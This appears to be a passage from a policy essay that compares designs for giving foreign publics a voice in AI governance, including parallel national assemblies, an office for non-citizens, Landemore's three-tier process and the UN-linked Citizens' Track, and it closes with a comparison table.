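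A government that promises to reply to a panel will also want some influence over it, but Landemore and Tang want a global assembly to be independent of national governments. One compromise would be for the government to choose which decision the panel discusses and for the organiser to choose the witnesses.

The 2021 assembly finished its sessions in under twelve weeks, so deliberation needn't take long, but getting to the first session takes longer. In March 2025 Patel and Wilson expected a new, permanent Global Citizens' Assembly to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026. At the end of May 2026 Davies was still recommending that future UN Dialogues explore such an assembly, and hoping that a UN commitment would help raise the money. A global panel could report by the end of 2027, but only if someone secured the funds and the addressee in the first half of that year.

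### One question in several countries

Organisers could instead hold a panel in each country, so that participants would not have to travel. Organisers in the United States, Britain, Peru, Kenya and India, for example, would agree on one question, one set of briefing papers and one final ballot. Each would draw a panel from its own population, and all the panels would hear the same witnesses by video during the same few weeks. The organisers would publish the results side by side and send them to each panel's own government and to the host governments.

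The senator would then have a report from her own constituents, which she has a reason to read, along with a record of how people elsewhere judged the same risk. Large disagreements between the two would show her where American policy was likely to cause resentment abroad. Stanford's forum with Americans and Indians is a small precedent. According to Davies, the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, whose members include UN agencies, governments and universities, is planning deliberative polls on AI in more than 100 countries. If participants were asked how much catastrophic risk they would accept, and for what benefit, the polls would provide the comparison between deliberating publics that is still missing.

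Self-organised community assemblies like those of 2021 would be less useful for this purpose. Their members are not randomly selected, so a difference between a meeting in Lima and one in Nairobi might only reflect who turned up.

An advantage of parallel panels is that if Beijing refused to allow one, or the Indian organisers fell behind, the others could still report. Panels in five countries could plausibly finish in 2027, but panels in a hundred probably could not.

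However, the Kenyans would contribute only to the Kenyan report. If the Americans accepted a risk that the Kenyans refused, Congress could follow the Americans and disregard the Kenyans. The organisers could make this less likely by pausing halfway so that the panels could read one another's provisional conclusions, ask questions by video and respond to objections before they voted. The Americans could change their minds after this exchange, but they would not have to. Davies has proposed a similar link between citizens' meetings around the world and experts at the UN Dialogue. He drew on the People's Panel on AI, whose members questioned experts who had taken part in the 2023 summit.

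### Foreign witnesses and an office for non-citizens

A host legislature could hear from outsiders while leaving deliberation to its own citizens. It would convene a citizens' assembly and reserve part of the evidence, perhaps a quarter, for people from exposed countries. An official from Services Australia, for instance, could tell an American assembly how her agency learned of the Medicare breach. The assembly would have to answer these witnesses' main objections in its report.

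Of all the designs, this one would reach decision-makers most easily, because the legislature would have ordered the report and it would come from people who can vote. It is also one of the fastest, since an assembly in one country can finish in a few months.

Letting the organiser choose the witnesses is a serious problem. An organiser who wanted an easy meeting could invite a friendly diplomat and a satisfied customer from Lagos, then claim to have consulted Africa. This would be another case of Png's "paradox of participation". Letting panels or independent groups in the exposed countries choose the witnesses would fix much of this, although the witnesses would still have no vote on the recommendation.

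An office for non-citizens would give outside publics a permanent voice. The political theorist Dennis Thompson suggested in 1999 that a state might have a tribune to speak for non-citizens. In Congress, such an office could estimate each AI bill's effects abroad, take complaints from foreigners, question witnesses at hearings and propose amendments, but it would have no vote.

Unlike an assembly, the office would still exist a year later to check whether a regulator had done what it promised, and its staff could hold security clearances. Someone with a clearance could have asked, before the confidential June order to Anthropic, what the order would mean for hospitals abroad that relied on the company's models.

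Legislatures have created comparable posts for other people who can't vote. Wales has a commissioner for future generations. Israel's parliament appointed one in 2001 but let the post lapse after a single five-year term, which suggests that a legislature can easily drop an adviser who represents people without votes.

It is also odd for an American official to speak for billions of foreigners without having asked them. On Sean Gray's account of usurpation, this wrongs them even if she guesses correctly what they want. Unlike future generations, people in other countries can tell her, so the law could require her to present the conclusions of any properly run assembly abroad. Congress has not yet passed a general AI law, so it is unlikely to create the office by the end of 2027. A single committee might appoint someone to do part of the job sooner.

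### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore would begin with the AI companies because they already reach a large share of humanity. In her first tier, the companies would use their AI models to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would combine the answers into an interim draft within months and show where regions disagree. In the second tier, people would debate one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft. The third tier would consist of local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. Their results would go to a final global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore thinks the UN would be the natural convener of this assembly.

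The fastest tier comes first so that there is at least a draft if time runs out before the slower tiers can take over. No other design in this section could consult so many people so soon.

But it would put the companies in charge of a consultation on how to restrict them. The companies would hold the answers and own the models used to summarise them. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) describes similar exercises commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company could benefit without falsifying anything, by asking people what they want from AI but never asking whether the company should stop training larger models.

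Landemore sees part of this danger. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' outputs often reflected more extreme views than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society. A summary by such models could misrepresent nearly everyone. She would therefore have models from different companies draft the text together, with a record of where their versions differ, and rely on the later tiers to correct the draft. She admits that a few companies would still control all the models. Independent researchers could check the draft more reliably if the companies had to give them the answers, with names removed, and someone else wrote the questions.

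The first tier also gives people a rather limited role, because answering a chatbot's questions isn't deliberation. It would miss the 2.2 billion people who are offline. It would also miss most people in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, unless Chinese companies accepted Landemore's invitation to join.

Her design is weakest on authority. She compares the resulting constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which gained weight over decades. The draft could be ready in months, but its influence might take much longer. She expects governments that refuse to take part to face consequences sooner, including exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for chips and computing power. This threat might work on Britain or India, but it is much less frightening to the United States, which itself restricts other countries'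 access to chips.

### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI would connect public deliberation to the UN Dialogue. Connected by Data (2026) and its partners, including the Iswe Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, launched it at a roundtable in Geneva on the Dialogue's second day. Davies's submission to the UN describes how it would work:

1. The Dialogue shows its participants what existing public deliberations on AI have found, and asks the scientific panel to fill gaps in the evidence on public attitudes.
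2. It identifies questions that need wider discussion and invites communities around the world to hold assemblies on them, which report to the 2027 session.
3. Later sessions provide "docking points" for a transnational assembly, such as a chance to influence the agenda beforehand and a slot in the main programme.
4. A permanent body tracks what the Dialogue did with the public's contributions and tells the participants.

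The fourth step would improve on most consultations about AI, where people seldom learn what happened to their views. The plan also includes outreach through community organisations to people who are offline. But the Dialogue has no authority over developers, so even an assembly that connected to it as planned could have no effect on a training run.

Davies claims in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that participation "cuts through geopolitical and corporate gridlock". The 2021 Global Assembly doesn't support a claim that strong, and his best example of influence comes from a single country. In 2025 the British education ministry commissioned a six-week dialogue on generative AI with more than 1,000 students. Davies says it led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The ministry could rewrite its own standards, but the UN has no such power over the standards of frontier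 developers.

He answers that the UN doesn't have to run or enforce anything. By showing that it will listen, it can give scattered local groups a reason to work on the same questions, and their conclusions can then support action at every level of government. On this view, the Track would serve as much to coordinate assemblies as to influence the UN. The organisers could also send the same results to Washington.

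Like the proposal from its critics Verhulst and Chwalisz, the Citizens' Track on AI relies heavily on local assemblies. It also lists among its supporters the Data Tank, which Verhulst co-founded. In September 2026 the campaign was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for those assemblies. Some could finish before the New York session in May, but a transnational assembly on that timetable looks unlikely. The submission's priorities are capacity-building, AI's social effects, compatible rules, and transparency and human oversight. Catastrophic risk is not among them, so someone would have to add the question this dispute is about.

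### How the designs compare

| Design | Reaches an authority that can bind developers | Part for exposed people | Could report by the end of 2027 | Readings of the confinement view it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global panel reporting to host governments | Yes, if a government promises a reply | Members with a vote | Possibly | Addressee |
| Parallel assemblies on one question | Yes, most easily through the host panels | Full part at home, none in the host panels' reports | Yes, for a few countries | Addressee; also priority, if host panels go first |
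| Host assembly with foreign witnesses | Yes | Evidence only | Yes | All three |
| Office for non-citizens | Yes | An official speaks for them | Unlikely, except within one committee | All three |
| Landemore's three tiers | Not directly | Thin at first, fuller later | First tier only | None as proposed |
| Citizens' Track | No, it reports to the UN | Full part in community assemblies | Some local results | None as proposed |

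The entries for authority mostly describe the United States. Britain would first have to pass a law on frontier models, and none of these designs has a reliable way to reach the Chinese government. The two that rely on the UN may have a slight advantage in China, since its government champions international cooperation and would find it awkward to dismiss a UN-backed assembly.

A defender of the exclusive reading, on which only host publics deliberate, can accept foreign witnesses and an office for non-citizens because both leave every vote with the host public or its representatives. These two designs also give exposed people the least influence.

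Parallel assemblies, with the host panels going first, are the natural choice for a defender of the priority reading. The organisers could set the dates and secure the budget for the later round before the first panel met, so that it would be harder to cancel. The host government could also agree not to reply until the outside panels had reported. This would delay the reply by some months, so it suits a decision about next year's rules better than an emergency response.

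The addressee reading allows the widest choice. It permits both the global panel and parallel assemblies. It would also permit Landemore's constitution and the results of the Citizens' Track if their organisers addressed them to host governments as well as to the UN.

The designs can also be combined. Panels in Kenya and Peru could meet first and choose the witnesses for an American assembly, and an office in Congress could present the panels' reports. Americans would still write the recommendation to their own government. This arrangement would address the practical worries about speed and political attention almost as well as a purely American assembly. The exclusive reading, taken strictly, would still forbid it, and a defender of that reading would have to explain what harm is done when Kenyans deliberate in Nairobi about a danger to Kenya.
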